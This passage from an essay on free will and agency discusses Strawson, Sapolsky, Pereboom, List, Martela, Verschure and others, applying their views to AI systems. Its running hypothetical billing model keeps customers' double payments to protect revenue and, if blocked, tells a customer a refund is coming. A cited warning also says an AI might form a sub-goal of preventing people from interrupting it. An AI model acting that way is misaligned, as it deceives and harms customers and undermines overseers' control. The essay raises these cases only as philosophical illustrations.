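4. She could make such a choice only in the light of preferences and values she already had. Call these P1.
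5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must also have chosen P1, in the light of still earlier preferences and values, P2.
6. The same is true of P2, and so on without end. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices.
7. So Ruth is not truly responsible for keeping the money, and nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson's argument does not depend on the past fixing the future. If a random event in Ruth's brain made her greedy when she was six, she did not choose that event, and the same is true of a random event while she is making up her mind. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but whether they try and how well they succeed depend on how they already were, or on luck. He therefore raises the luck objection against Kane's theory too. Imagining a self that stands apart from Ruth's character and judges what it inclines her to do does not help either,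 since that self would also decide as it does because of how it is.

The regress also applies to machines. Training set the parameters of the seeded model, and the quantum model's photon device only adds events that the model did not choose. The regress would still apply to a model that could rewrite its own parameters, because its existing parameters would govern how it rewrote them. If a machine can't be responsible because it did not make itself, then a person can't be responsible either.

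Compatibilists reject step 2. They hold Ruth responsible if she acts on her own reasons, without threats or compulsions, however she came to have those reasons. Strawson grants that the word "responsible" can be used this way, but he thinks most people believe in something stronger. Nearly all his students accepted the argument, and the two who had rejected it in fifteen years were both religious, but that is thin evidence about what most people believe. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports the demand for self-creation and partly contradicts it. People make allowances for a brutal childhood, for example, but they also blame cruel adults without asking who made them cruel. So Strawson has a good case that nobody could deserve hell, but it is less clear that everyday blame requires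 such strong responsibility.

### Sapolsky's case from biology

The neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky (2023), in *Determined*, reaches the same conclusion by tracing behaviour back through its causes. *In defense of our lives as biological machines* (2025), his reply to critics, gives the example of a customer who asks for chocolate ice cream. Perhaps the smell of chocolate tempted her half a minute ago. A miserable day may have raised her stress hormones, which make people more averse to risk, so she sticks to her usual flavour. Years of experience have altered the networks in her brain. Her childhood and her time in the womb shaped the frontal cortex, on which her self-control depends, and her genes specify her taste receptors. Her ancestors matter too, because if they kept no herds, they may have passed on a culture in which milk is only for infants. She can choose chocolate because she wants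 it, but she didn't choose to become someone who would want it then.

A long list of causes does not show that they fully determine a decision. Sapolsky says in his notes to *Determined* that the findings he cites are about averages, and that there are always exceptions. If stress makes people more cautious on average, one person's choice might still be undetermined. He replies that science keeps finding biological causes for what people used to call laziness or bad character, as it did with dyslexia, and that believers in free will should now have to show where it fits in. This is a good reason to expect scientists to find more causes, but it doesn't prove determinism.

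Sapolsky rejects the idea that chaos leaves room for free will. An exercise in the notes to the book uses rows of boxes. A box is filled if exactly one of the boxes above it is filled, counting the one directly overhead and its neighbours. If every box in a starting row of five is filled, the next row is empty. If the last box starts empty instead, the first seven rows all contain filled boxes. A small change at the start has a large effect, but the rule fixes every row. In his reply to critics, however, Sapolsky says that because of chaos the future was not already determined just after the Big Bang. This claim confuses determinism with predictability, and his argument doesn't need it.

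Sapolsky raises three problems for free will based on quantum events. Chance events among particles would have to add up to something large enough to affect behaviour. If they did, they would produce random behaviour, not the fairly steady character that people praise or blame. And nobody has explained how a person could control the chance events. The Information Philosopher's *Robert M. Sapolsky* objects that determinism conflicts with evolution, which depends on random genetic errors. But natural selection only requires that errors occur regardless of whether they are useful, and determined errors can meet that requirement.

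Sapolsky also doubts that the noisy firing of nerve cells is very random, because the nervous system regulates when it happens. He compares the firing to an acting student improvising within limits set by the teacher. Brembs and Mitchell treat the same regulation as part of what makes an animal an agent, so their disagreement with Sapolsky is not about the biology.

Philosophers have mostly criticised how Sapolsky uses the science. In a 2023 review of *Determined*, John Martin Fischer complains that Sapolsky makes indeterminism part of the meaning of "free will" and so never argues against compatibilism. Adam Piovarchy makes a similar complaint in The Conversation's *A Stanford professor says science shows free will doesn't exist*. Fischer also rejects one of the book's main analogies, that people stopped blaming epileptics for their seizures once they understood the cause, and that blame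 will disappear in the same way as science explains the rest of behaviour. He calls this a hasty generalisation, because only some causes take away a person's ability to respond to reasons, while others are how that ability works.

Sapolsky's best answer is that the customer had no control over becoming the person she is. This is Strawson's step 2, with biology added to explain where her preferences came from. Fischer is right that more biology won't show whether step 2 is true.

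### Pereboom's four cases

The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues for what Sapolsky assumes. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills someone called White for his own advantage. In all of them, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. He is not acting on an irresistible urge, and he endorses the desire he acts on. He would have decided differently given certain other reasons, and he can understand moral reasons and sometimes acts on them. The cases differ in how much Plum is manipulated, as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains in its account of the argument.

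- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by a radio-like device. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill. He would not have done so otherwise.
- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly. They intended this to lead to the killing, and in his present circumstances it does.
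- **Case 3.** Nobody tampered with Plum's brain, but his community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist, and this training determines his decision.
- **Case 4.** Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true. The past and the laws of nature lead to his selfish reasoning and to the killing.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. He says the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does. Unlike the consequence argument, his does not depend on whether Plum could have done otherwise. Pereboom doesn't claim that determinism is true, but he thinks chance would give people no more control. He calls his position hard incompatibilism.

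A company's language model can resemble different cases in the series, depending on where its goals came from. Suppose the billing model writes "keep" because it has a goal of protecting revenue. If an engineer put the goal there by altering the model's internal activity just before it answered, this resembles Case 1. If the company designed the training to make the model keep overpayments, this resembles Case 2. If the company just rewarded replies that brought in money, as Plum's community encouraged selfishness, Case 3 is closer. If the goal came from the human writing the model was trained on, without anyone wanting or noticing it, Case 4 is the closest match. A real model's goals may come from several of these sources at once.

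The comparison with Plum assumes that the model meets the compatibilist conditions. Engineers can test whether it would write "refund" if it had a good reason to. It is harder to tell whether it endorses its goals, and philosophers dispute whether those goals are its own. If the model fails the conditions, a compatibilist already has grounds for not holding it responsible, and Pereboom's argument is unnecessary. If it meets them, being trained by a company does not by itself set it apart from people, whose parents and teachers trained them, so one would have to show how the company's training is different.

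### Two replies to the four cases

The "hard-line" reply is that Plum is responsible even in Case 1, because he meets the compatibilist conditions there too. Its defenders start from Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary person in a determined world. It is not obvious that he lacks responsibility there, so if the cases are alike, it is not obvious that he lacks it in Case 1 either. Pereboom answers that people who think about Case 4 tend to overlook the hidden causes of the decision, which Case 1 makes vivid. But Case 1 also draws attention to the neuroscientists, which may distract people from Plum. On the hard-line view, an engineer who steers the billing model towards "keep" is to blame for doing so, but this would not excuse the model if it met the compatibilist conditions.

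The "soft-line" reply is that the cases differ in a relevant way. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that if the causes of Plum's behaviour in Case 1 run through what the neuroscientists are doing to him, he is not exercising his own agency and so isn't even acting intentionally. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, argues that Case 1 is ambiguous about what causes Plum's behaviour. If the neuroscientists do nearly everything, Plum hardly acts, but if they only give him a push, a compatibilist can say that he is responsible.

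Pereboom has tried to remove this difference. In the current version of Case 1, the neuroscientists press the button once and let Plum reason, instead of controlling him throughout as they did in earlier versions. Another possible difference is that somebody else intends the killing in Cases 1 and 2. To remove it, Pereboom suggests replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by accident. He thinks Plum would still not be responsible, though a compatibilist could compare the machine's effects to those of an odd upbringing.

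Ordinary people seem to distinguish manipulation from other causes. Vonasch, Danielson and Mele gave people four stories about someone whose genes, neurons, culture or existing tastes influenced a choice, and for each story between 79 and 92 per cent said the person had free will. Most said the person lacked free will in a fifth story, where a drug and a brain implant controlled the behaviour. Sapolsky, who reports these figures, points out that the urge in the fifth story is irresistible by definition. Plum's desire is not irresistible, so the result gives the soft line less support than it appears to.

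Buckareff's reply would also be of limited use in excusing a trained model. It applies to interference during the decision, but engineers normally finish training a model before it answers customers. The engineers don't control each answer, just as Plum's teachers in Case 3 don't control the killing.

### What sceptics keep

Many critics take scepticism to mean that people are passive. Eclectic Inquiries' *Determinism is not Fatalism* attributes this to confusing determinism with fatalism. Oedipus was fated to kill his father and marry his mother whatever he wanted and however hard he tried to avoid it. Under determinism, by contrast, what people want and try to do is among the causes of what happens. Pereboom gives the example of a man who promised to help a friend clean up his yard. The man thinks about breaking the promise, weighs the reasons and decides to keep it, and the friendship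 benefits. Even if all of this was determined, his deliberation made a difference, because if he had deliberated differently, he would have broken the promise and the friendship would have suffered.

Andrada (2025), in *Agency in a Deterministic World*, thinks that Sapolsky plays down how much people can shape themselves by changing their surroundings, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens' song. Sapolsky replies that pigeons can do something similar. In a 1974 experiment by the psychologist George Ainslie, a pigeon could peck a lever for a small amount of food or wait for a larger amount, and 95 per cent pecked. Ainslie then added a second lever that blocked the first. About 30 per cent of the pigeons learned to peck the second lever, which forced them to wait for the larger reward. Sapolsky takes this to show that an animal can manage its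 own weaknesses without free will, and perhaps without being conscious of them. He adds that nobody chooses to be the sort of creature that pecks the second lever.

Sceptics about free will can accept that people act for reasons, learn and make plans. They can also call people agents, and perhaps some machines too, if agency requires only these abilities. But they deny that anyone deserves suffering or reward just because of what they knowingly did. A sceptic may still scold a child or thank a friend, as long as the reason is the good it will do.

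### Quarantine for people and machines

If nobody deserves punishment, sceptics need another reason for locking up a murderer. Pereboom and Gregg Caruso compare him to someone with a dangerous infection. Carriers are often not to blame for their illness, but the state may isolate them to protect others. It may not treat them more harshly than safety requires, and it should try to cure them and release them when the danger has passed. In *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, Caruso calls this the public health-quarantine model. He argues that governments should focus mainly on preventing crime by dealing with its causes, such as poverty and untreated mental illness, as public health officials try to prevent epidemics.

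Fischer objects that the quarantine model is too lenient towards people who have done terrible things. Anders Breivik murdered sixty-nine people at a summer camp in Norway and received a sentence of twenty-one years, the longest available. If he had sincerely reformed after one year, there would be no reason under the quarantine model to hold him for the other twenty. Fischer asks whether it would have been right to release Hitler on the same grounds. A sceptic can say that nobody could be sure enough of Hitler's reform to take the risk. That would justify keeping him locked up, but it doesn't address Fischer's claim that Hitler ought to be punished for what he did even if he were harmless, and sceptics have to reject that claim.

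In *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, McCormick raises the opposite worry, that the model may be too harsh on the innocent. If being dangerous is enough to justify restraining someone, the state might lock up people who have not committed a crime. Pereboom and Caruso reply that liberty matters a great deal, that predictions about who will commit a crime are often wrong, and that the state must use the least restrictive measure that works.

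This framework carries over easily to a dangerous machine, since it never relied on free will. Suppose the billing model starts emptying customers' accounts. The company may disconnect it without first deciding whether it is to blame, or whether its choices are determined. But some features of the model would change:

- **Limits on restraint.** The rule against unnecessary hardship protects the carrier's interests. If the machine has no interests, the only costs of shutting it down fall on the people who use it. If it can suffer, something like the original rule applies.
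- **What to isolate.** Locking up one person contains the threat from that person. Disconnecting one copy of a language model does little good if a thousand others run on the same parameters, so a quarantine would have to cover them all.
- **Acting early.** Detaining people who have done nothing wrong is the most troubling implication of the model for human beings. For a machine without interests it is just testing before release, and there is no presumption of liberty to overcome.
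- **Release.** A company could retrain the model and return it to service, but only with good evidence that the danger had gone. An apology from the model would not be enough.

Prevention would fall to the companies that build such systems and to governments. Sceptics can support fines and inspections that make carelessness less common, even though they can't say that a careless executive deserves to suffer.

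### The sleepwalker and the planner

Rob Henderson, writing in WSJ Free Expression's *Free Will Is Undefeated*, argues that scepticism about free will erases an obvious moral difference. He borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom. One man thrashes in his sleep, breaks his wife's nose and is horrified when he wakes up. Another resents his wife, waits until she is asleep, hits her in the face and pretends it was an accident. Henderson thinks that if nobody really chooses anything, both men are like the sleeper.

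The biologist Jerry Coyne replied in *Rob Henderson completely messes up when discussing free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) that no determinist he knows would treat a man who planned an attack on his wife the same as a man who struck a blow in his sleep. Coyne thinks the planner should be punished because he acted from malice and may well attack his wife or someone else again, while the sleeper is unlikely to repeat the blow. Coyne also says that people deserve praise and blame, but he means that praise and blame encourage good behaviour and discourage bad.

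Future danger can't be the whole difference, though. Suppose the sleeper thrashes every night, while the planner is so ashamed that he will never hit anyone again. The sleeper is now more dangerous, but what the planner did still seems worse. A sceptic can explain part of this. The planner used his intelligence to hurt his wife, so she can demand an explanation and an apology, and he can see why he was wrong. It would be pointless to argue with the sleeper about what he did while unconscious. He needs a separate bed or a doctor. If Henderson insists that the planner also deserves to suffer, the sceptic disagrees.

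Henderson also accuses sceptics of exempting themselves from their own view by treating criminals as products of circumstance while expecting educated readers to redesign the courts. But sceptics think that both criminals and readers make choices, and that neither group chose what made them who they are.

A sceptic can draw the same kind of distinction between machines. A faulty memory chip might make the billing model write "keep" when it had computed "refund". Another model might detect the double payment and write "keep" because that serves its goal of protecting revenue. The engineers can replace the chip, but if they stop the other model from writing "keep", it may try to hold on to the money another way, such as by telling the customer that the refund is on its way.

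## The view that determinism is the wrong test of agency

Some philosophers think the right way to tell whether something is an agent is to see whether goals explain what it does. On their view, it doesn't matter whether the parts of a brain or a computer follow deterministic laws. For example, engineers who say that the billing model kept a customer's money to protect revenue are explaining its behavior by a goal, without mentioning logic gates or random numbers. Their explanation would be just as good if the chips worked on some other principle. These philosophers disagree about which machines qualify as agents.

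### Explaining by beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume it will work as designed, as they do when setting an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they treat it as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Someone playing chess against a computer normally takes the intentional stance. She can't calculate what its circuits will do, but she expects it to notice and take her undefended queen.

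Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that people can predict usefully and in detail from the intentional stance. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats successful explanations of this kind as evidence that something really is an agent, rather than as what makes it one, just as successful explanations in terms of gravity are evidence that gravity exists.

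### List's three conditions

List holds that a person, animal or machine has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** There are different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

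List intends his criteria to match those a judge uses to decide whether someone signed a contract freely. The judge asks whether the person was competent, and not sleepwalking or acting under a compulsion. She doesn't ask whether the person broke the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed his character.

List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how things should be, or a ranking of outcomes. Many people doubt that language models have either. Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", which string words together according to the statistics of their training text. A model may also answer the same question differently when someone rewords it, and a stable belief should not change with the wording. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that an accurate internal picture of the world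 would help a model predict the next token, so training might produce one. Whether it does is "largely an empirical matter". Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models had learned internal representations of where places are and when events happened, and that these stayed much the same when the prompt changed. Engineers could look for something similar in the billing model, such as an internal state that occurs when, and only when, a customer has paid twice, whether the letter is polite or furious. They would also need evidence of goals, because a representation of how things are is not a desire.

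List thinks that anything that meets the first condition also meets the second. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter could choose between several parties and that she picked one by comparing them in terms of what she wanted. Someone who asks why the billing model wrote "keep" rather than "refund" likewise assumes that "refund" was an option. Dennett sometimes dropped this condition. He cited Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could not do otherwise when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. People still regard his refusal as free. List answers that Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

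The third condition requires that the model would not write "keep" without the goal of protecting revenue, and that it would still write "keep" if it had that goal in other, similar circumstances. Engineers can test the first requirement by changing the goal and the second by rewording the letters. The exact pattern of electrical signals in the chips fails the first test because it is too specific to be what made the difference, as a slightly different pattern would have led to the same word. A model that writes "keep" because of a faulty memory chip also fails, since it would have done so without the goal.

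Randomness makes this condition harder to meet. With the same goals, the seeded model can produce either word depending on the seed, so the goals explain the probabilities but not which word it produces. Libertarians want chance somewhere in the process of choosing, but a model meets List's test of control more easily if its goals reliably lead to one answer.

List also argues against free-will sceptics. Economists, historians and lawyers all explain what people do by their choices, and he thinks giving up free will would mean explaining people the way physicists explain air molecules. This argument works against anyone who denies that people choose, but not against Pereboom, who denies only that people deserve to suffer for what they choose.

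### How a determined system can have alternatives

If a program's rules fix its next state, it seems never to face a real choice between two options. List answers that it can, because whether a system is deterministic depends on the level of description. Suppose that a system has just four complete, fully detailed states, or micro-states. State 1 is always followed by 3, and state 2 is always followed by 4:

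1 → 3

2 → 4

The system is deterministic, since every state that has a successor has only one. Now describe it more coarsely. Call its state A if it is in 1 or 2, B if it is in 3, and C if it is in 4. These are macro-states. If the system is in A, the next state may be B, because it may have been in 1, or C, because it may have been in 2:

A → B or C

The system is indeterministic at this level. Micro-states 1 and 2 could be the seeded model with two different seeds. A would then be "has noticed the double payment and is deciding what to write", B "writes 'refund'", and C "writes 'keep'".

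A coarse description doesn't always add alternatives. If state 2 were also followed by 3, A would always lead to B. It can also remove indeterminism. If 1 and 2 could each lead to either 3 or 4 by chance, and 3 and 4 counted as a single macro-state, A would always lead to that macro-state. So whether a system is deterministic at one level doesn't settle whether it is deterministic at another. List concludes that free will requires alternatives at the level of choices, whatever happens in the logic gates. He adds that the whole choice-making system has free will, not the computer it runs on, just as Ruth chooses and her brain does not.

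An obvious objection is that what happens next seems open only because we don't know enough. "A" leaves out whether the system is in 1 or 2, and anyone who knew that would know what came next. Similarly, the worn wheel in the first section seemed to stick by chance until the description included its chipped tooth. Laplace would have made the same objection about Ruth.

List's reply draws on *Emergent Chance* (2015), in which he and Marcus Pivato argued that chance at a higher level is not just a measure of what people don't know. Someone could know everything about Ruth's beliefs, desires and options, and her whole history described in those terms, and both outcomes would still be possible given all of it. To rule one out, they would have to describe nerve cells, and the differences between 1 and 2 are not differences in what Ruth believes or wants. List thinks that if beliefs and options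 best explain what she does, there is no reason to regard the possibilities at that level as less real than those below.

A thought experiment by Dennett supports part of this. He imagined Martians who could predict the behavior of every particle on Earth without ever thinking of people as having beliefs. They could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered some shares. But although they would know every micro-state, they would miss the fact that he could have placed the same order by quite different movements, with the same effect on the market.

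So the openness of A is a fact about A and doesn't depend on what anybody knows. But this may not be the openness people want. Ruth is in A, but she is also in 1 or in 2, and if she is in 1 she will refund the money. Incompatibilists ask whether she could have done otherwise given *everything* about her situation, while List asks whether she could have done so given only the things that explain choices. Lewis's answer to the consequence argument left this same disagreement about "could have" unresolved, and the four states don't resolve it either.

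This kind of openness is also common. The macro-state of a coin spinning in the air allows either heads or tails, even though the coin's exact motion determines the result. The other two conditions therefore have to exclude coins, but they are hard to reconcile with the levels argument. Suppose A includes all of Ruth's beliefs and desires and can still lead to either a refund or no refund. Then nothing at the level of beliefs and desires explains which outcome occurs, and the luck objection applies again at that level. If her reasons do determine the outcome, A can lead only to B.

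List's example suggests how he might respond. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink in restaurants, so his friends can predict what he will choose. He still says that he could choose something else. Here "could" seems to mean that wine is among the options he is able to order, not that a man with exactly his tastes sometimes orders it. That is a sensible meaning, and the one that explanations of votes and purchases need. But wine could be an option in this sense even if his beliefs and desires fully determined his order, so this meaning of "could" does not depend on indeterminism at any level.

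### Thermostats and chess programs

A thermostat also seems to fit List's conditions. One can say that it "believes" the room is too cold, "wants" it to be 20 degrees, and "chooses" to turn on the heating. A simple chess program considers every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. List doesn't want to credit either with free will, so he adds a rule. People should attribute free will to something only if treating it as a choice-making agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. A thermostat is easy to explain as a mechanical switch. The chess program is a fixed function that takes each arrangement of the board to the next one, and this explanation needs no mention of choice. (List concedes in a note that if one has to use the program's scoring of positions to define that function, one may not have got rid of choice after all.)

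The rule can be more or less strict. In a preprint of *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) asked whether seeing a system as an agent was "explanatorily indispensable". The final version requires only "good explanatory reasons" for doing so. The billing model might pass the second test and fail the first if talking about its goals helped explain its replies, but engineers could also explain them by listing the phrases in a letter that trigger each one.

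List also suggests that an AI system would qualify if it were so complex that non-intentional explanations were practically infeasible. Complexity can't be enough, because the intentional explanation also has to succeed. Nobody can explain a thunderstorm molecule by molecule, but explaining it by the storm's goals would be no better. What is feasible also depends on who is explaining. Dennett's Martians could explain even Ruth's behavior without mentioning beliefs and desires, so List needs the point that they would be missing something. He then has to say the same about explaining the strongest chess programs, which evaluate positions with large neural networks, because commentators can hardly explain their moves without mentioning threats and plans. List can accept that such a program has a little free will, confined to the board, since he says that free will comes in degrees, but then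 his rule excludes only simple programs.

### Agents that choose their own tasks

List sets out conditions and leaves open whether any existing AI system meets them. *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies much the same conditions and concludes that some existing systems meet them. Its subject is the generative agent, a language model connected to a memory and to tools for planning and acting. Its two examples are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and the "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with abilities like those of present-day drones.

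In a summary quoted on Stephen Downes's website, Voyager's developers say that it explores the game without human intervention. It proposes its own tasks, aiming to explore as much as possible. It writes a program to carry out each task, checks the result, and uses any errors to improve the program. It stores working programs in a library to use in harder tasks later.

In *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's press release about the paper, Martela says that people have to assume such agents have free will to understand them and predict what they will do. His evidence is therefore how well the assumption works, which is fairly persuasive for Voyager. If Voyager has just made a stone pickaxe, an observer can guess that it may look for iron next, but could hardly work that out from the language model's parameters. The drone is weaker evidence because it is fictional.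 It can make the conditions clearer, but it can't show that any real drone meets them.

Martela says these agents have "functional" free will, as opposed to "physical" free will. List avoids the distinction because it might suggest that the functional kind is second-best. He thinks there is only one kind of free will, and that it is a property of agents rather than of physics.

Many AI systems do nothing until someone gives them an instruction. Sven Nyholm has argued that people should therefore see them as one side of a collaboration in which humans start and supervise the work. Christian List replies that a system can have free will while it is making choices, much as a hibernating animal remains an agent. He also imagines a drone that patrols a coast for months and deals with threats nobody had listed in advance. Such a drone would act on its own initiative, even though someone had sent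 it there.

### Whether an agent's goals must be its own

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also set determinism aside, but unlike Martela they conclude that current AI systems lack even basic agency. Their example of a basic agent is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to stay alive. An AI system optimises for something that people specified, so they consider its pursuit of goals "more apparent than real". They add that language models respond mechanically to prompts and don't learn from experience as they go along.

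The point about learning applies better to a plain chatbot than to newer agents. Voyager keeps the skills it acquires, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes methods that let a model adapt while it works on a task. The point about goals is more important, but if it is about where goals come from, it seems to exclude too much. A bacterium didn't choose to seek food. Evolution built it to do so, just as engineers build a model to answer letters. Pereboom's case of Professor Plum raises the same difficulty for people.

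Formosa and colleagues have a better argument about full autonomy, which they think requires more than basic agency. An autonomous agent can set and change its own goals, has a decent range of worthwhile options, and can question its own values. They illustrate the second requirement with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can drink his drop of water now or later but can't direct his own life through that choice. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise.

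This argument depends on what a system can do with its goals now, so engineers can look for evidence. They could give the billing model good reasons to think that protecting revenue is a bad goal in some cases, and see whether it changes the goal, keeps the change in later work and applies it to cases they had not mentioned. A written statement that it had changed its mind would not be enough. A model that can't revise its values could still be an agent in the ordinary sense, just as someone who has never been able to question an oppressive upbringing may lack full autonomy but still acts and pursues goals.

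Chai and Railton avoid drawing a single line. They describe agency in terms of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

1. representing the environment, oneself and the available actions
2. having goals and using resources to pursue them
3. working out how good the results of each action are likely to be
4. choosing an action on that basis
5. planning a series of actions and monitoring progress
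6. learning when results differ from expectations
7. doing all this without outside control

A sponge larva has almost no nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a room and starts up when it detects dust. Chai and Railton are willing to call both low-grade agents, because the behaviour of each is organised around a task. A grain of sand might take the same path as the larva, but only because the current carried it. Calling the larva and the vacuum cleaner agents doesn't conflict with List's rule about thermostats, because that rule is about free will, which a minimal agent can lack.

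Chai and Railton agree with Formosa and colleagues that, for now, people usually set a system's final goal and leave it to work out the steps, as when a passenger gives a driverless taxi an address. But they think nothing in the idea of agency requires this, and they point out that a system can have considerable independence in how it pursues a goal it was given. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and found moves that surprised experts, although its developers had decided what counted as winning. Chai and Railton also warn that a system which forms its own sub-goals may form some that nobody wants, such as preventing people from interrupting it. A company worried about its billing model would still face this risk if it had set the model's final goal itself.

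*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment that bears on this dispute. The researchers ran agents built on several language models without giving them any task. The agents did not behave at random. Some always set about producing things, others investigated their own workings, and others built up increasingly abstract ideas, and which they did depended largely on the underlying model. So a language model can bring tendencies to a situation that nobody put in the instructions. Those tendencies presumably came from training, however, and the researchers had set the agents up to run in a continuing loop. Someone who thinks an agent must be the original source of its goals will not be impressed. The result does count against the idea that a model has no direction at all until a user supplies one. (The paper says that some models showed one pattern "deterministically",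 which here means only that they did so consistently.)

### Verschure's six capacities

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure treats free will as a problem of control, which animals had to solve once they lived among others whose intentions they could not see. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026) lists six abilities that he thinks are all necessary. Ruth's decision about the double payment can illustrate them.

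- **Active decoupling.** She can think about things that are not in front of her, such as the customer opening her reply.
- **Endogenous drive.** Her goals grow out of needs of her own.
- **Leeway.** She can come up with several courses of action, including some that nothing in the letter suggests.
- **Normative self-governance.** She works out what others expect, accepts some of it as binding, and can hold back an impulse because of it.
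- **Diachronic integrity.** If she decides to send a refund and the phone rings, she still sends it afterwards.
- **Experiential ownership.** She can tell what she did from what merely happened.

None of the six requires a break in the chain of causes. Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, writes the agent's next state as a function of its present state and its inputs:

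Ψ(t+1) = D(Ψ(t), u(t))

Ψ is the state of the agent, and u is what it senses from the world and from its own body. This rule has the same form as the one for Turing's wheel and lever. Deliberation is a separate process, which Verschure divides into four stages. The agent compresses its situation into a summary, expands this into several imagined courses of action, selects one, and acts on it if it passes a set of checks. If the action fails the checks, the agent goes back and imagines more. An act is free to the degree that it results from the agent's own deliberation. Leeway disappears if the agent can think of only one option or if the activity that generates options becomes formless, so adding noise will not necessarily make an agent freer.

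Verschure thinks people could build a machine with all six capacities, and he describes systems based on today's large models as partial versions of the architecture. The hardest capacity for these systems is endogenous drive, because he defines it as being moved by one's own needs and "not by supplied reward". The billing model learned from rewards its makers supplied, and it needs nothing. Mitchell's theory of agency similarly requires an agent to keep itself going. This test is clearer than asking where goals came from, because it concerns what happens to the agent now. Ruth's body will fail if she doesn't eat, whatever role evolution played in shaping her goals. But it is hard to see why something must keep itself going in order to act. An engineer could give a robot a battery that it had to keep charged. The robot would then have something like a need, but it might deliberate exactly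 as before.

Verschure proposes a set of tests, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy, in which researchers would interfere with the process that is supposed to provide a capacity. They would predict which internal quantity should change first and how the behaviour should then change. If they disrupted whatever generates alternatives, for example, the system should consider fewer of them. Conversation with a machine would not be enough, because a language model can say that it felt torn without having compared any options. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), which denies that language models are autonomous agents, makes the related demand that purposes be tied to the mechanisms that produce them.

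The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* gives an example of what the tests could reveal. A system that always obeys a rule may weigh the rule against other considerations, or it may have a filter that blocks certain outputs. The billing model might never write "keep" because it takes honesty into account, or because a separate program deletes the word. Customers would see the same replies either way. Engineers could tell the difference by switching off the filter, but an outsider who can only send letters might not be able to, in which case the suite would leave the capacity undetermined. Most of the experiments have not been done, so the tests do not yet support a verdict on any particular system.

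Martela would accept good predictions as evidence of agency, while Verschure wants to know what produces the behaviour. List is somewhere between them. He starts from explanations, but his condition of causal control also requires that changing a goal would change the action, which engineers can check only by intervening.

### Consciousness and responsibility

Whether a machine has free will is a different question from whether it has experiences. List argues that one can describe free will from the outside, by what a system pursues and what makes a difference to its actions. Consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be the system. There could in principle be an agent that met all three conditions and felt nothing, or a being that had experiences but could not act. In animals the two usually go together, and some researchers think the link is necessary. Verschure, for example, ties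 responsibility to consciousness because he thinks an agent takes credit and blame into account by consciously reflecting on its past acts.

Formosa and colleagues think that bacteria are agents without being conscious, and they allow that future machines might be moral agents of a limited kind without being conscious either. But they think consciousness is necessary for being a *moral patient*, meaning something that others can wrong. A future machine could therefore have duties to people without people having any to it. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that present AI agents have experiences, but they note that a system that models its own states may have the beginnings of a different sort of consciousness, the ability to use information about itself to guide action.

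Free will and moral responsibility are harder to separate, because many philosophers define the first by the second. A review for the John Templeton Foundation (2020) describes free will as the kind of control that makes someone a suitable target for practices such as blame, praise and punishment. List uses the term more narrowly, treating free will as necessary for responsibility but not enough. Chimpanzees probably meet his three conditions for free will, but we don't hold them responsible, because responsibility also requires the ability to understand moral reasons. Similarly, the billing model could, in List's sense, freely keep a customer's money without deserving blame.

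Martela agrees that free will is not sufficient for responsibility, but he also says that responsibility may move from developers to the AI agent itself. That doesn't follow from the three conditions, and it would be convenient for developers. Chai and Railton expect responsibility in the near future to lie with whoever makes or uses the system, though they think societies may eventually hold AI agents accountable the way they do corporations. A court can fine a company or break it up without supposing that it has a mind separate from those of its staff, and restricting an AI agent's resources might teach it to behave differently. But when a service runs many agents at once and its owner keeps replacing them, it may be hard to say which one to restrict.

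### What philosophers and the public believe

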